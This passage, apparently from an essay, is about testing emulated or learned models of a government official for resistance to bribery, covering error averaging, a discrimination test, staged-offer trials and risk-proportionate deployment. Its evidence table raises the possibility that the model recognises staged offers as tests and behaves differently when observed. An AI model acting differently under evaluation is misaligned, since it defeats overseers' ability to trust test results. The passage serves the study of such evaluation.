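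For example, a model might get the strength of each of a neuron's 10,000 equally strong synapses wrong by 1 per cent. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the neuron's total input is off by about 0.01 per cent. If every synapse is too strong, the total is 1 per cent too high. In an excitatory loop with a gain of 0.95, that would raise the steady response from 20 to about 24.7. A test that accepts any synapse within 2 per cent would pass the model in both cases.

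Evaluators could catch much of this by also checking the average signed error over many synapses, since averaging shrinks random errors but not systematic ones. But the evaluators would need unbiased instruments. Blue Brain's team, for example, had to correct published synaptic strengths that were too low.

Replying to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a different standard, in which a judge about as capable as the modeller tries to tell the simulation from the original by their inputs and outputs. The judge could learn to look for whichever differences matter. However, the test would require running the whole simulated brain, which raises the ethical problem again, and the judge, like any other tester, could miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 offers.

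Small circuits can therefore show that a method of copying tissue works, and an evaluator should test them first because the tests are cheap and probably harmless. But a circuit as small as a pair of cortical columns cannot produce behaviour such as accepting a bribe. Somebody would eventually have to run the whole emulation to learn how it behaves, preferably in few trials, starting with mild ones, and with a way for the emulation to stop them.

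### An evidence argument for the official

A learned model of the official is the only kind anyone could build today, and it is also easier to test. Its developers should begin with a claim specific enough to be proved false: "This version of the model, working at normal speed on contracts like those it was tested on, will accept fewer than 1 in 100 improper offers, traceable or not, during the next six months."

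Suppose they then collect the following evidence, and that every result is favourable.

| Test and result | What it supports | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model matches her answers to new interview questions much better than a typical colleague's answers do | It has learned something about her in particular | Interviews record what she says, not what she does |
| It refuses 3,000 staged offers, in 300 separately written scenarios with ten versions each | It accepts less than about 1% of offers like these | Contractors may think of a 301st scenario |
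| It refuses equally often with and without apparent witnesses | Its refusals don't depend on obvious signs of observation | It may recognise both kinds of offer as tests |
| A control model, built in the same way from a convicted bribe-taker's records, accepts many of the offers | The tests can detect at least one kind of corruption | Other kinds may look different |
| It gives way to proper corrections and refuses improper orders, including under tight deadlines | It accepts supervision without obeying everyone | The tests cover only the pressures that somebody tried |
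| It works alongside her for six months, and its answers to a repeated set of offers don't change | It is stable over that period | Later learning, edits or new duties could change it |

The second row gives a range because the limit depends on whether the trials are independent. It is 0.1 per cent if all 3,000 are, but 1 per cent if the model treats the ten versions of each scenario alike. The ministry should plan for the higher figure. Without the control in the fourth row, 3,000 refusals might mean only that models built in this way never accept anything.

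Suppose the ministry first considers using the model to recommend stationery suppliers, with a person signing each contract. If ten improper offers arrive each year, a 1 per cent acceptance rate means about one corrupt recommendation in ten years. The person signing might catch it, and if not, the loss might be €2,000. The evidence is good enough for that use. The ministry could probably manage with only the second, third and fourth tests, because the amount of evidence should match the risk.

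Now suppose the ministry wants the model to award bridge contracts on its own. If 500 improper offers arrive each year, the same rate means five corrupt awards a year. At €5 million each, they would cost €25 million a year, excluding the cost of any bridge collapse. To expect only one corrupt award in ten years, the ministry would have to show that the model accepts fewer than 1 in 5,000 improper offers. That would take about 15,000 separately written scenarios without a failure. Contractors with that much to gain would also work hard to find an offer unlike any of those tested. The evidence in the table doesn't justify this use. The ministry could let the model read the bids and flag suspicious ones, but a person should still award the contracts.
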